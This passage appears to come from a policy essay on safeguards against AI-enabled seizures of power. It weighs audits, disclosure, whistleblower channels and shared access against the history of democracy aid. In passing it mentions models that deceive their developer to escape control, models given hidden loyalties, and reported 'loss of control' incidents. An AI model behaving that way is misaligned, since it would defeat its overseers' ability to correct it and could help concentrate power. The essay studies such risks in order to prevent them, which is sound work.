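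A government can also use its legal powers to override limits set by its supplier. In May 2026, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described an order under consideration in Washington that could restrict companies' efforts to block government use of their models. The government would have a legitimate reason for such an order, since voters did not elect AI companies to decide what the army may do. But the same power would help a president who wanted to remove a contractual limit on his own conduct. Terms set by the legislature and enforceable in court would address both concerns better than terms a company and a ministry negotiate in private.

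### Disclosure, whistleblowers and shared access

Telling voters about their politicians' records shortly before an election had no overall effect in the first Metaketa. A published safety report could fail in the same way, because few voters will read it and those who do can't easily punish the company. Information worked better in Indonesia when villagers learned exactly how much rice the state owed them. This suggests that companies should have to publicly answer questions that have a clear right answer, such as who may change a model's instructions and whether anyone has a version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

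The Illinois law relies less on the public than those information campaigns did. Companies must publish a redacted summary of each audit, but the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue. That makes the law more like the audits in Java, which reduced theft even though officials had little reason to fear prosecution.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* may be of limited use against a seizure of power because of what it counts as dangerous. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and someone could take over a government without doing either. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that companies must also report incidents in which a model deceives its developer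 to escape control, but a model might not count as deceiving the developer if the company's own leaders had ordered its loyalty.

Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap, because employees may know things that an outside auditor never sees. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to set up anonymous channels for internal reports and will prohibit retaliation. But the anonymous comment forms in Java helped only when schools handed them out, which kept village officials from choosing who received one. A company's own channel has the same weakness if the complaint is about the people in charge, so employees also need a safe way to reach a regulator.

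AI company employees may soon need whistleblower protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whistleblower protection also becomes less useful as AI replaces staff, because fewer people are left to notice problems.

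Sharing access to AI has no close precedent, though donors did something similar when they paid for exit polls and independent news in Ukraine, which gave the government's opponents their own source of evidence. If legislators and courts could use AI as good as the president's, they could check his claims and perhaps detect a plot. But powerful AI can do more than supply evidence, and each new user might misuse it, for example to design a weapon. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests sharing access widely when that is safe and otherwise only with several trusted bodies. Outside evaluators now have some access, but the accord gives legislators and judges none.

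### Is the record discouraging, encouraging or irrelevant?

A pessimist can point out that most measured effects, including that of American democracy aid, were small even before rulers resisted and tended to shrink when they did. Governments that felt threatened restricted foreign-funded groups, and donors often withdrew. A person trying to seize control of a great power would have far more to gain than a village head in Java, and more ways to obstruct the safeguards.

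The best reply is that donors spread small budgets over more than a hundred countries and usually acted after the ruler had become hostile, whereas AI safeguards could focus on a few companies before anyone has tried to seize power. Company leaders who don't plan to seize power have less reason to fight an audit for hidden loyalties than Milošević had to fight an exit poll. This reply is fairly strong, but companies also resist for commercial reasons. Their dispute with evaluators over publication, for example, was largely about trade secrets.

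One reason for optimism is that juntas after the Cold War held elections much sooner than earlier juntas had, probably in part because Western governments threatened to cut off aid. Pressure has also won concessions from an AI company. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

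Juntas often gave up very little, which counts against this reading. Coup leaders in Chad, Gabon and Guinea held elections and won them. An AI company could likewise hire an auditor for a narrow review and carry on as before. The attorneys general have also already given their one-time approval, as the EU did when it admitted members, so their leverage now depends on the courts. California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. The optimistic case is therefore stronger for companies, which need courts and investors, than for presidents.

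The record may also be a poor guide, because most of it concerns foreigners trying to influence other people's governments. Donors could offer or withhold money, but they could not send inspectors into a president's office or prosecute him. Most of the proposed AI safeguards would be domestic laws enforced by domestic regulators, who have more authority than donors and are harder for a leader to discredit as foreign agents.

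But some of the most useful evidence comes from domestic monitoring. Indonesia's own auditors inspected the roads, and Ghanaian civic groups observed Ghana's elections. In both cases the threat of exposure or punishment changed behaviour, though some of the misconduct took other forms. A domestic regulator may also lose its advantage over a foreign donor in the most dangerous case, when a president is the one trying to seize power. The officials who enforce federal law work for him, and a state attorney general may have little more power over him than a foreign donor would. So the record is a poor guide to how well the state can supervise a company, but a much better one to how hard it is to restrain a head of government.

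### Why tractability is hard to judge

80,000 Hours thinks that preventing extreme concentrations of power through AI is so neglected that "it's hard to tell yet how tractable it is". As of September 2025, it knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It sees some reason for optimism in technical measures such as audits and better security, but warns that the forces behind the problem may be too strong to stop.

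It also argues that the work could backfire. Publicity could prompt ambitious people to consider seizing power, or convince rivals that they must do so before somebody else does. Closer government control of AI companies could make a takeover by a company less likely but a takeover by officials more likely. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It regards audits and transparency rules as safer because they are harder to misuse than detailed studies of how to seize power.

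The history of democracy assistance makes the first of these dangers more credible. After the electoral revolutions, rulers tightened restrictions on foreign-backed groups, and Western organisations made this easier by exaggerating their own role. That is a reason to be modest in public about what safeguards can achieve, and to avoid secret programmes that would look like a conspiracy if exposed.

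An invented example shows how much an estimate of tractability depends on the weight given to history. Suppose the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power is 10% and a package of safeguards costs $100 million. Someone who reasons only from how the safeguards are supposed to work expects them to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. A pessimist thinks the historical record implies a reduction of 0.5 points, and an optimist thinks it implies 3. The combined estimate is

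R = wH + (1 − w)D

where H is the reduction implied by history, D is the 2 points from direct reasoning, and w is the weight on history.

| Weight on the historical record (all figures invented) | Risk reduction if history is discouraging | Risk reduction if history is encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |
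| 80% | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 100% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

At a weight of 20%, the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates are close enough that they would probably make the same decision. At 100%, the pessimist thinks a point of risk reduction costs $200 million, while the optimist thinks it costs $33 million.

A small chance of harm matters most to people who already expect little benefit from the safeguards. If there is a 10% chance that they backfire and raise the risk by 3 points, the expected reduction becomes 0.9R − 0.3. The optimist's estimate falls from 3 points to 2.4, while the pessimist's falls from 0.5 to 0.15, which raises the pessimist's cost per point to about $670 million.

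No study gives the real values of H or D, because none of the research on aid, observers or coups measured the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power. The right weight for the historical record also differs between safeguards. It should be high for voluntary pledges, since their weakness comes from incentives that AI doesn't change, and low for technical tests for hidden loyalties, which have no real historical equivalent. For legally required audits it is probably in between, at least until Illinois's first audits show whether auditors find serious faults and whether the attorney general acts on them.
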